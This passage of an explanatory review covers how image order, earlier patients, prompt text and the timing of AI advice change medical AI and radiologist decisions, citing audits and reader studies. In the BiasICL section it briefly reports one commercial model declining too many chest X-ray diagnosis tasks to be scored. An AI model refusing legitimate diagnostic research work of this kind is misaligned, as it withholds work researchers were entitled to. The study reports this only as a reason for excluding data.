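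The same memory can cause errors if it carries over into the next patient's examination. Suppose a program raises an alert when at least six of the last ten frames look abnormal, and one patient's recording ends with ten abnormal frames. If the program doesn't clear its record of those frames before the next recording, the alert stays on for the first four frames even if they are all normal. At 30 frames a second, that is about an eighth of a second and probably harmless. If the program applied the same 60% rule to the last 300 frames, and all of them were abnormal, the false alert would last four seconds.

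A recurrent state can last even longer. If *u* stays at 0.1, about 4% of the old state remains after 30 frames. If it stays at 0.01, about 74% remains after 30 frames and 5% after 300. A leftover trace of a polyp might cause a false alert, or a program that avoids repeat alerts for a polyp it has already marked might miss a similar one in the next patient.

Time between patients does not by itself prevent one patient's images from affecting the next patient's result. Serial dependence in people fades within seconds, but a program's memory typically changes only when a new frame arrives. If the software stays open with the video off between two examinations, the last frame of one patient directly precedes the first frame of the next, even half an hour later. A server that analyses stored recordings may leave no gap between patients.

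Memory can also cause problems within one patient's examination. An ultrasound may move from the liver to a kidney, or from one breast to the other, and the earlier frames then provide little information about the new tissue. Clearing the state between patients would not prevent this. Ideally, a network would learn to raise *u* when the view changes abruptly, but Higashi and colleagues' networks still showed a pull when successive random patches were similar. Two patients' polyps can also look similar, so a network cannot rely on an abrupt change in the image to detect a new patient.

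### Deployed medical classifiers

The studies in this section used research networks, and those that tested medical images used existing data sets. None measured an order effect in a deployed medical classifier. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large general-purpose models adapted to medical images, finds that the direct evidence on continual adaptation comes mostly from benchmark tasks in a set order, not from following clinical change over time. The review concludes that current evidence does not favour any trigger, memory mechanism or schedule for updates.

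The risk to patients therefore depends on how each product works. A locked product, the type the FDA had typically cleared by 2019, would not carry test-time adaptation from one patient to the next, but it could still normalise by the current compute batch or keep a memory between recordings. If it does neither, its output for a given image should vary only by rounding differences.

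## Image order and earlier text in vision-language models

A classifier that scores one image at a time receives no information from other patients unless its design allows it, for instance through batch normalisation. A vision-language model's input can include several images, worked examples and an earlier conversation, any of which may affect its answer. The model may still be strictly stateless, but its current input is the whole prompt, not just the patient's image.

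### One sequence of tokens

The software first turns the prompt into a sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token usually represents a small patch of the picture. If a prompt contains two images followed by a question, the model receives their tokens in that order, with information about each token's position.

The model then processes the row in layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens, in proportions that the model calculates from their content. In most models that generate text, a token can take in information only from itself and the tokens before it. The second image's tokens can therefore take in information from the first image, but not the other way round.

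A toy model shows how image order can change the answer. Suppose each image has a number that measures how abnormal it looks. The first image keeps its number, and the second image's number is replaced by the average of the two. The question's value is the average of the two resulting numbers, and the program answers "abnormal" if that value is above 2. Image A starts at 4 and image B at 0. If A comes first, it stays at 4 and B becomes 2, so the question's value is 3 and the answer is "abnormal". If B comes first, it stays at 0 and A becomes 2, so the question's value is 1 and the answer is not "abnormal". Training can teach a real model to compensate, but this design does not guarantee that order will make no difference.

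Worked examples enter in the same way. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single View*, write the probability of an answer *y* as

P(*y* | (*I*₁, *T*₁), …, (*I*ₖ, *T*ₖ), *I*_query, *T*_query),

where each *I* is an image and each *T* is its text. The *k* examples stand on the same side of the bar as the patient's own image, so the model has to work out from the content which images belong to someone else.

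### Same patient or another patient

Whether an answer may properly change depends on what moves within the prompt.

| What changes | Whose images move | What the order may properly affect |
|---|---|---|
| The order of images within one case | The patient's own | The answer, if the order carries meaning, as with scans before and after treatment |
| The order of worked examples | Other patients', with correct diagnoses | Nothing |
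| Which patient's case came earlier in the conversation | Another patient's, usually with the model's own answer | Nothing, if the patients are unrelated |

Experiments that add an irrelevant report or raise the share of cancers among the examples change the content of the prompt, whereas tests of order only rearrange it. Both can show that a model responds to things it should ignore, but a model that does well on one may do badly on the other.

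### The Facet-Probe audit

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) reports the broadest test of order, an audit called Facet-Probe. The audit, run in May 2026, covered 18 models and used 12 data sets and more than 400,000 trials. Six of the models were commercial, two each from Google (Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI (ChatGPT 5.5 and 5.4-mini). The other twelve had downloadable weights and included two sizes of MedGemma, Google's medical model.

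For each question, the researchers drew six random orders of the parts they were shuffling. If fewer than six orders existed, they repeated some. With two images, for example, there are only two possible orders. An item counts as a flip if the six answers are not all the same:

flip*ᵢ* = 1 if item *i* received more than one distinct answer, and 0 otherwise.

The flip rate for *N* items is then

flip rate = (1/*N*) Σ flip*ᵢ*.

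When the researchers shuffled multiple-choice options, they tracked the content of the chosen option rather than its letter. They did not count a model as flipping if it chose the right answer as option B and chose it again after it moved to D.

This measure counts random variation as well as order effects. Suppose a model ignores order but randomly gives a second answer in 5% of runs. The chance that six runs all agree is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so its flip rate would be about 26%. The rate also tends to rise with the number of runs, so studies with different numbers of runs are hard to compare.

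Paruchuri and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they gave the model the same order six times. The estimate of the order effect is

Δ = flip rate over six orders − flip rate over six runs of one order.

They set the temperature, which determines how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Commercial services can still return different answers to identical requests at that setting, so the control remains necessary, but it covered only the two Gemini models and some of the tasks.

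### Image order on a medical test

The audit's medical image test was MedFrameQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, each about two to five frames from medical videos. The researchers removed five of 200 questions that referred explicitly to an image's position, leaving 195. The table gives the Gemini results on these and on MedXpertQA, a test of expert medical knowledge for which the researchers shuffled retrieved text passages instead of images.

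| Model and test | Six orders | One order six times | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1, images | 10% | 3% | 7 |
| Gemini-Flash 3, images | 14% | 10% | 4 |
| Gemini-Pro 3.1, text passages | 20% | 11% | 9 |
| Gemini-Flash 3, text passages | 21% | 15% | 6 |

On the image questions, the differences are about 14 items for Gemini-Pro and 8 for Gemini-Flash. The Flash result is weak evidence of an order effect, because repetition alone would be expected to produce most of its flips. In a separate check of 150 items, the audit's uncertainty interval for Gemini-Pro's flip rate was about 8 points either way.

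Some of the remaining flips could also be reasonable. *Beyond Single View* describes the MedFrameQA frames as temporally coherent, so their order may help show what happens in a procedure. A question can depend on that order without mentioning a "first" or "last" image. All the frames belong to one case, so the test does not show whether one patient's image affects the answer about another patient.

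The averages over all tasks are much higher than the medical image results. The next table gives flip rates without subtracting random variation.

| What the audit shuffled | Mean of 18 models | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 36% | 11% | 57% | 43% |
| Evidence passages | 41% | 13% | 58% | 46% |
| Ranked documents | 26% | 8% | 34% | 25% |
| Images | 24% | 10% | 19% | 19% |
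| Text and images together | 50% | 25% | 77% | 51% |
| Average | 35% | 13% | 49% | 37% |

Gemini-Pro had the lowest average flip rate of any model, at 13.4%. More capable models generally flipped less, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between capability and flip rate. The researchers claim this pattern only for the models they tested, because models from the same family share data and design, and the capability score comes from the same trials as the flip rates.

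Medical training did not make MedGemma unusually stable. Both sizes flipped more often than the overall average, though less often than average when only images moved. Their 19% flip rate for image order combines MedFrameQA with a small general set, and the audit does not report their MedFrameQA results separately. They also had no same-order control, but the researchers set the downloadable models to always pick the most probable next token. This should leave little random variation, so most of MedGemma's flips probably come from order.

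A model can have a low flip rate for images because it ignores them. If it answered from the question alone, it would give the same answer in every order. Interpreting the flip rate therefore also requires some measure of whether the model uses the images. The experiments with misleading text described below suggest that MedGemma often relies on images very little.

### Changes to the prompt

If models give too much weight to order, the simplest remedy would be to reword the prompt. Paruchuri and colleagues tried several rewordings, mostly on the two Gemini models. In the most successful, the model rewrote the evidence in a standard form and then answered from its own version.

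| Test | Model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text passages | Gemini-Pro | 30% | 18% |
| Medical text passages | Gemini-Flash | 26% | 30% |
| Visual mathematics | Gemini-Pro | 29% | 29% |
| Visual mathematics | Gemini-Flash | 35% | 35% |

The improvement appeared in one model on one kind of task, and it is uncertain because each test used only 50 or 100 items. Gemini-Pro's flip rate on the medical passages was 20% in the control experiment and 30% in this experiment before any change to the prompt, a gap nearly as large as the improvement. The audit does not report the method's effect on MedFrameQA, so its value for medical image order is unknown.

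Combining methods raised the flip rate. When the researchers added a step in which the model reconciled several passes, Gemini-Pro's flip rate on the medical passages went back up from 18% to 29%, and Gemini-Flash's rose from 30% to 40%. A short disclaimer about order also raised the flip rate, by an average of 2 points across five models and by 4 to 6 points in Gemini-Flash and the smaller MedGemma.

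Gemini-Pro's flip rate on the medical passages fell from 41% to 28% as its reasoning limit rose from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens, but hardly changed on an easier general test. Running each question twice and withholding the answer when the runs disagreed raised accuracy from 62.9% to 64.8%, but only on the four-fifths of questions that still got an answer.

### Irrelevant and contradictory text

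In a hospital, a model is likely to receive text from the patient's record along with the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested how much this text affects a model's decisions. They gave eight models 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half with exactly one of five abnormalities, and asked whether each was abnormal.

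In one experiment, the researchers kept the X-ray but replaced the accompanying text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17% and MedGemma's from 76% to 28%. When they instead replaced the X-ray and kept the text, the models mostly gave the original answer. Accuracy measured against the original patient's diagnosis fell only from 83% to 82% for GPT-5 and from 76% to 72% for MedGemma.

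These numbers are close to what the two commercial models would have scored if they had ignored the X-ray. Both scored 83% from the text alone, so a model that always followed the text would be right about 83% of the time when the text matched the X-ray and about 17% of the time when the text contradicted it. GPT-5 scored 67% and Gemini 3 Pro 68% from the X-ray alone, so both could use the images, but they gave them almost no weight once text was available. An instruction to put the image first made no meaningful difference.

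The test may exaggerate how often this would cause harm. The correct answers follow a labelling scheme that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, which gives text an advantage over the image. A swapped record is also an extreme case. In ordinary use the text is usually about the right patient, and a doctor would want the model to use it.

In *When Prompts Mislead*, Park and Park (2026) found the same weakness in FundusExpert-1B, a small model for photographs of the retina. The model had to decide whether each image showed a haemorrhage or drusen (yellow deposits). Outlining the lesion on the image raised accuracy from 58% to 75%. Adding a sentence that named the wrong finding lowered accuracy to 46%, even though the outline was still there. Asking the model to describe the lesions step by step before answering lowered it further, to 36%.

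They also tested text that made no claim about the patient. Adding a general description of what drusen look like to the prompt raised the share of drusen cases the model detected from 82% to 90%, while describing haemorrhages instead lowered it to 72%. The description shifted answers toward whichever finding it mentioned. An earlier patient's report left in the prompt might have a similar effect, but the study covers one small model and two findings, with 50 images of the relevant finding in each test.

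Restrepo and colleagues placed up to five earlier reports before the current X-ray and its text. They had GPT-5 write these reports, which were dated 3 to 12 months before the current examination and covered a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray. Accuracy fell slightly in the commercial models, from 86% to 84% in GPT-5 and from 86% to 85% in Gemini 3 Pro. It fell from 84% to 80% in MedGemma, from 85% to 71% in the newer MedGemma 1.5, and from 79% to 66% in LLaVA 1.5, an older general model.

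The paper calls these reports irrelevant, but the researchers deliberately made them contradict the current diagnosis. If the current X-ray was abnormal, every earlier report was normal, and vice versa. A normal knee says nothing about a lung, so a model that changed its answer because of a knee report was clearly wrong to do so. But a normal chest X-ray from a few months ago is a relevant part of the patient's history. The averages don't show which reports worsened the models' answers, or whether neutral reports would have done so too.

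The experiment shows that more contradictory history can reduce accuracy, particularly in weaker models. It does not show whether a report has more influence when it comes first or last, because the researchers did not rearrange the reports.

The paper also reports a negative flip rate, which it defines as the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. The published figures, however, appear to be shares of all cases. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 83% to 17% correct in the text-swapping test, so about 80% of its correct answers must have become wrong, but the reported rate is 66%. The figures for earlier reports, such as 1.3% to 2.8% for GPT-5, may therefore be somewhat too low as shares of correct answers. They also leave out wrong answers that became right, so they are not comparable with the audit's flip rates.

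### Worked examples from other patients

Users can adapt a general model to a medical task, without changing its weights, by putting other patients' images and known diagnoses in the prompt before the new case. This is called in-context learning.

In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues studied how the mix of examples affects diagnosis by three commercial models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tasks were to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant and to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The researchers left out Claude's X-ray results because it declined to answer too often.

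Researchers kept the number of example patients in the prompt constant and raised the share with a positive diagnosis. The models then gave positive diagnoses more often to the same test patients, even though the example patients were unrelated to them. The relationship between the share of positive examples and the rate of positive diagnoses was mostly close to linear.

Part of this shift could be sensible, as it could be for human readers who see an unusual run of cancers, because a model with no information about the clinic might reasonably estimate the disease rate from the examples. The error arises when someone chooses the examples for teaching, with far more disease than is found in the clinic, and the model applies that rate to the clinic's images.

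The models also picked up different rates for different groups. When the examples showed more malignancy in one skin-tone group than in the other, the models' predictions for the two groups diverged by up to about 30 percentage points. For men and women on chest X-rays, the largest difference was about 10 points. The researchers suggest that the difference was smaller for sex because the models could recognise skin tone easily but identified sex from an X-ray much less accurately.

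Balancing the examples did not remove every difference. When the examples had equal malignancy rates for dark and light skin, GPT-4o predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often in patients with dark skin, though it had shown little difference without examples. Something other than the overall rates must have caused this gap, but the study does not identify it.

These experiments vary the composition of the examples and do not isolate the effect of their order. Each result combines three runs that differed in both the choice and the order of examples, so the spread between runs reflects both. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which text-only models predicted a label too often if it appeared last in the prompt. To test for this effect with medical images, researchers would need to keep the same examples and move, say, a malignant one from the beginning of the prompt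 to the end.

To save time and money, the researchers also put several test questions into a single prompt, a method they call batch querying. Test patients therefore shared a token sequence with each other as well as with the examples. The order or choice of the other test patients could have affected the model's answer for a given patient, but the researchers did not examine this. A hospital that used batch querying would need to check for this effect.

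### Earlier answers in a conversation

An earlier patient's case may also remain in the prompt when a user works through a list of patients in one conversation. Chat software generally resends the earlier exchanges to the model with each new question, so the tenth patient's prompt may contain nine other patients' images and the model's answers about them. Those answers may be wrong, unlike the diagnoses in carefully chosen examples.

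None of the experiments above varied the previous patient's image and diagnosis in such a conversation while keeping the next case the same. The closest evidence on conversation comes from outside medicine. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) examined whether a large language model's (LLM's) judgment changes after a run of mostly positive or mostly negative answers. The title stands for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments".

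The study used three text-only yes-or-no tasks: judging whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether an online comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was a healthy choice. None was a medical diagnosis, and Temkit lists medical triage among the areas the study did not test. Each task had 21 test items. The model judged every item both in a fresh conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges about clear-cut items. The earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no", or evenly split.

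Temkit tested twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and the open-weight Llama and Qwen families, repeated each condition ten times, and collected 84,088 responses. The bias score for an item is

*B* = P(target answer after the history) − P(target answer in a fresh conversation).

The target is "yes" after a mostly-yes history and "no" after a mostly-no or balanced one. The average score was −0.054, or 5.4 percentage points, which is small compared with the spread of the scores (0.17 standard deviations). Ten of the twelve models had averages that differed significantly from zero.

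The direction of the shift is uncertain because the paper's formula and text conflict. Temkit describes the average as a move toward "no", but under the formula, a negative score after a mostly-no history means the model answered "no" less often than in a fresh conversation.

| Earlier answers | Average score | Implied change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | 11.3 points more |
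| Evenly divided | −0.101 | 10.1 points more |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | 5.3 points more |

On this reading, any history made "yes" more likely, by about 9 points on average. The increase was larger after a run of "no" answers than after a run of "yes" answers, which would be a shift away from the earlier answers. Two other results in the paper support this reading. In the code task, Temkit measured the probability of the first word and found "yes" more likely after both mostly-yes and mostly-no histories than in a fresh conversation. The paper's five examples of the largest shifts in ambiguous comments all went from ten "no" answers to ten "yes" answers after a mostly-no history.

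Counting changes in any direction gives a clearer result. The most common answer differed from the one in a fresh conversation in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The figure was about 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Chance probably explains some of these changes, since the models ran at a temperature of 1 and the study did not subtract the rate at which answers change when the same history is rerun. But in most cases the model had given the same answer in all its fresh runs, so chance is unlikely to explain all the changes.

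Items that a model answered inconsistently across fresh conversations shifted more (0.36 standard deviations) than items it always answered the same way (0.15). If the same held for medical images, a model's earlier answers would most affect its reading of doubtful findings. The average shift was about the same after five exchanges as after fifty.

Temkit also tested whether the position of the biased exchanges matters. Two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, judged the code items after 50 exchanges, 45 balanced and five leaning toward "no". The average score was −0.36 with the five at the start, −0.39 with them at the end and −0.38 with them spread out. These differences were not significant (p = 0.91), and the paper concludes that position is irrelevant.

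However, the same two models scored −0.30 and −0.45 on the same items after 50 balanced exchanges, an average of about −0.38. The five biased exchanges therefore seem to have added nothing to the effect of a balanced history, wherever they appeared, so this test cannot show whether the position of biased exchanges changes their effect.

A history of similar judgments had a much larger effect than a long conversation on other subjects. After 50 factual questions, such as one about the capital of France, GPT-4.1 Nano's score was only −0.05 and Llama's was −0.18. This suggests that a series of chest X-rays in one conversation would be riskier than an equally long exchange of general questions, though the experiment included no medical images.

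In the experiment that most resembles a reading list, three models each judged all 21 items of a task in one conversation, so their own answers became part of the conversation history. Temkit either sorted the items from clearly good to ambiguous to clearly bad, or mixed items with expected answers of "yes" and "no". The average score was −0.015 with the sorted list and −0.116 with the mixed one, a significant difference (p < 0.0001).

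Because the items were the same, this is evidence of an order effect. How the effect developed along the list is less clear. "No" answers became more common toward the end of the sorted list, but the bad items were there, so this would have happened even if the model had judged each item separately. The mixed list removed that trend, but its average shift from the answers in fresh conversations was larger. Mixing the cases may therefore stop a run of similar answers from building up without making each judgment independent of the earlier ones.

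## How the timing and track record of AI advice affect readers

Order can affect how a radiologist uses diagnostic software in two ways. Within a case, the radiologist may see the software's advice before or after forming an opinion. Across cases, the software's recent successes or mistakes may change how much the radiologist relies on it for the next patient.

### Anchoring and automation bias in one case

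Suppose a reader studies a faint density on a mammogram without AI and puts the probability of cancer at 5%. The software then marks the density. It marks 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless densities, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reader's. A mark is nine times as common with cancer as without it, so the odds of cancer should rise from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of about 32%.

Anchoring means adjusting too little from an initial opinion or value. A reader who raises an estimate only from 5% to 10% has anchored on the first opinion. If the mark had appeared first, the reader could have anchored on it instead and given too little weight to the density's harmless appearance.

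Automation bias is following an automated recommendation when the other available evidence should have led to a different decision. Suppose software marks a density on a mammogram, but the density looks the same on a mammogram from six years ago, which makes cancer very unlikely. A reader who recalls the woman because of the mark shows automation bias. So does a reader who clears a mammogram with a visible cancer because the software didn't mark it.

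Serial dependence doesn't require any software. The density might look more irregular than it is because the previous woman had an irregular tumour.

The reader should take the software's advice into account, but the order in which the image and the advice appear shouldn't matter, because each multiplies the odds by a factor and the product is the same in either order. If the final answer depends on which came first, there is an order effect within the case.

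### Veterinary radiologists and two workflows

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how the timing of AI advice affects readers, using 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven radiologists saw the image and the AI's advice together. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the advice and could revise them. The advice gave a confidence level for every finding, with a red flag if it was 60% or more.

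| | Image and advice together | Provisional answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the software | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Images for which radiologists found the advice useful | 36% | 17% |

The difference in agreement was significant (p = 0.04), but it looks small partly because only 7% of the findings were present. Most of the agreement was about findings that neither the software nor the radiologist saw.

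Among radiologists who saw the advice immediately, the share of findings reported rose from 20% just below the software's confidence threshold for flagging to 48% just above it. Among those who gave provisional answers before seeing the advice, the share rose from 25% to 40%. The flags probably caused little of this second increase, since the group changed only 70 of its 10,560 provisional answers after seeing them. Findings just above the threshold may have been easier to see. The 13-percentage-point difference between the two increases is therefore a better estimate of the effect of showing the flags at the start than the first increase alone.

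Early advice improved accuracy when it was right and reduced it when it was wrong. On findings about which radiologists seldom disagree, those who saw correct advice immediately were 96% accurate, compared with 94% in the other group. When the advice was wrong, they were 62% accurate, compared with 66%. The flags also seemed to affect only the reporting of less urgent findings. Of the flagged findings that needed immediate care, the two groups reported 67% and 65%, but the researchers added this comparison after seeing their main results.

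Recording provisional answers didn't measurably slow the work, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

Radiologists who answered first may have anchored on their own opinions. They revised only 5% of the answers that conflicted with the software, although the software was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. That share follows from the published figures. The software was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, and they still disagreed on 11% after any revisions. Exactly one of them is right in any disagreement about whether a finding is present, so the software alone must have been right on about 7.5% of all findings and the radiologists alone on about 3.5%.

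That share is uncertain because the correct answers came from the majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists, and the researchers chose images on which those radiologists had disagreed. The participants also had only one image of each dog, no clinical history, and no responsibility for its treatment.

### The timing of marks on mammograms

A chapter of Gommers's thesis reports a study of the timing of AI advice in breast screening. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, under three conditions. In one, they had no AI software. In another, the AI software Transpara immediately showed its overall category of suspicion (low, intermediate or elevated) but marked suspicious areas only if the radiologist pressed a button. In the third, the category and marks both appeared immediately. The sessions were at least 18 days apart, and their order was random for each radiologist.

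The researchers deliberately included many mammograms on which the software did badly. For 48 of the 150, it gave a low score when there was cancer or a high score when there was none. The table gives the radiologists' AUC.

| | No software | Marks on request | Marks shown immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 mammograms | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| 102 with good advice | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
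| 48 with misleading advice | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |

Good advice significantly improved the radiologists' ranking of cases, and misleading advice significantly worsened it. The radiologists also tended to misjudge the mammograms that the software got wrong. Even without the software, their AUC on these cases was 0.383, which means they usually rated a healthy woman as more suspicious than a woman with cancer.

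The timing of the marks made no significant difference to the AUC. Reading time didn't differ significantly either, at 32 seconds without software and 35 seconds with it. Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to see the marks only on request.

However, both conditions with software showed the overall category immediately, so neither let the radiologist form an opinion before receiving any advice. The study could also have missed an effect of timing on cancers that the software scored too low. Radiologists recalled 27% of these cancers without software, 20% with marks on request and 12% with immediate marks. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the published percentages imply only nine such cancers.

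### How AI marks direct gaze

Gommers and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, used eye tracking to examine how AI advice changes a reader's search. Twelve Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without the AI software. As in the later timing study, the software showed an overall category immediately and its marks on request.

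| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Share of the breast area covered by gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the area around a cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time until the first look at that area | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Average reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

With software, the radiologists didn't reach the cancers significantly sooner, but they looked at them for significantly longer and searched significantly less of the rest of the breast. They covered 7.5% of the breast before asking for the software's marks and 4.7% afterwards.

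Average reading times were similar with and without the software, but radiologists using it spent less time on mammograms in the lowest risk category (20 seconds instead of 25) and more on those in the second-highest (47 seconds instead of 37). This is a sensible use of time if the categories are reliable, but it leaves readers less time to find a cancer that the software has put in the lowest category.

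### Experiments with wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had earlier measured how far radiologists follow wrong advice. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade for almost 80% of the mammograms with correct suggestions and fewer than 20% of those with wrong ones. The most experienced radiologists did so for 82% and 45.5%, respectively.

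These drops are large, but they come from comparing mammograms shown with correct advice to others shown with incorrect advice. The same mammograms were not compared with and without advice, so the drops don't show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made alone.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 experiment that also varied when the advice appeared. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, half of them malignant, under three conditions: without software, with software, and with software plus heat maps of the areas that influenced its recommendation. Without telling the readers, the researchers made 30% of the recommendations wrong but plausible by shifting them one category on a scale like BI-RADS.

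| Altered recommendations that led to a biased decision | Software only | Software and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before the reader's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Advice after a first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

When the advice came first, the researchers counted cases where the reader followed it and called this automation bias. When it came second, they counted cases where the reader changed a correct first impression to match it and called this anchoring-related revision bias. The second name is confusing because a reader anchored on a first opinion would change it too little, not too readily. Under the definition given earlier, both rows of the table are measures of automation bias.

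The least experienced readers were the most susceptible to wrong recommendations. With software only, they followed 41.7% of those that came first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced readers. But each group had just two radiologists, so the difference could reflect the individuals rather than their experience.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) examined mistakes by real software in a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 and summarised in an abstract, *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British screening programme interpreted 60 mammograms without software, then again six weeks later with a product from Lunit. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms and marked something in 14 that were cancer-free.

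On cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they used the software. On cancer-free mammograms that the software falsely marked, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, though it should have fallen if they had simply followed the marks.

One possible explanation is that readers can take a low score on a mark as evidence against cancer. The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, which scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out an area for recall without the software, but only two did with it.

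Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' gaze settled on a new point 0.44 times a second with the software and 0.47 times without it. The researchers interpret this as reduced search effort, in remarks quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, and a lower rate can also mean that each look lasted longer. Some readers may well have looked at the cancer and decided against recall because the software hadn't marked it.

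### Experiments with a fixed order of conditions

Taib and colleagues had all their readers work without software first. The 2025 gaze study used the same order, reusing unaided readings from an earlier experiment and adding a session with software at least seven weeks later. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) also used this order, with a six-week gap.

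In such a design, any difference between sessions could come from the software or from anything else that changed between them. Readers may remember some of the mammograms, get used to the display, or adjust their threshold after noticing how many cancers a test set contains. A gap of several weeks makes readers less likely to remember the mammograms, but it doesn't necessarily prevent the other changes.

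The problem is more serious for improvements than for losses, because practice and memory would normally raise accuracy. They could account for part of the rise in AUC from 0.93 to 0.97 in the gaze study, but they are a poor explanation for the fall in sensitivity that Taib and colleagues found.

A higher threshold in the second session is a better explanation for that fall, since it would also raise specificity. A rough calculation from signal detection theory suggests that if only the threshold had changed, specificity would have risen from 21% to about 51% as sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Specificity rose only to 39%, which suggests that readers also became worse at separating these cancers from these normal mammograms. This is weak evidence, because each group contained only 14 mammograms and the percentages are medians across readers.

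The timing study in the Radboud thesis is more convincing because it randomised the order of sessions. It found that good advice improved performance and misleading advice worsened it, so the same pattern in the other studies is probably not just due to their session order.

In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, the order of the conditions mainly affects the conclusion about heat maps. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as sequential, at least a month apart, and mentions no randomisation. If all the readers had the heat maps last, they may have learned to distrust the software after working through a whole session in which 30% of the recommendations were altered. This could have produced some of the drop from 36.1% to 17.8%. The comparison between advice given before and after a first reading is safer, because both occurred within the same condition.

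### Recent successes and mistakes

A reader can reasonably rely more on software with a better record. The order of its successes and mistakes should matter only if its reliability may have changed. If the software is right about eight patients out of ten, a reader who simply counts will estimate its reliability at 80%, whether the two mistakes came first or last.

If a reader gives recent cases more weight, the order of the software's correct and mistaken recommendations can change how much the reader trusts it. Suppose trust starts at 80%, then moves a fifth of the way toward 100% after each correct recommendation and a fifth of the way toward zero after each mistake. Two mistakes followed by eight correct recommendations leave trust at 92%, while eight correct recommendations followed by two mistakes leave it at 62%. The reader would then give the software's advice on the next patient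 quite different weight in the two cases, although its overall record is the same.

Giving recent cases extra weight makes sense after a software update or a change of mammography machine, because older results may no longer apply. Paola Clauser, in an editorial that Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good performance might make the opposite mistake and overlook a change after an update.

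The imaging experiments offer only hints about how readers respond to recent AI mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues' readers received ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, which may have made them more trusting. Testing this would have required a second group that saw the wrong suggestions first, and RSNA describes no such group.

The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study rated the usefulness of the advice after every image. The gap in ratings between the two workflows was under 10 percentage points for the first five images but reached 30 points for the last five, so opinions of the software seem to have diverged with experience. But the radiologists read the images in two sets of 20, so differences between the images may explain part of the change. The ratings also don't show whether the radiologists followed the advice.

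Direct evidence on how an algorithm's track record affects its users comes from tasks other than medical imaging. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2015 paper on algorithm aversion by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which summarizes its result in its subtitle, "People erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err." That research concerned forecasts, and it examined the effect of seeing an algorithm perform, not the effect of moving the same mistakes earlier or later in a sequence. None of the imaging experiments above varied when the mistakes appeared, so they can't show how much a recent mistake changes a radiologist's next decision.

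The result might not carry over to screening, because readers rarely find out immediately whether the software was right and have to judge it by their own opinion. A mark on obviously harmless tissue looks like a mistake, but if the software and the reader both miss a cancer, the reader may think the software was right. Some of the veterinary radiologists complained that the software was often inaccurate, even though it was more accurate than the participants overall.

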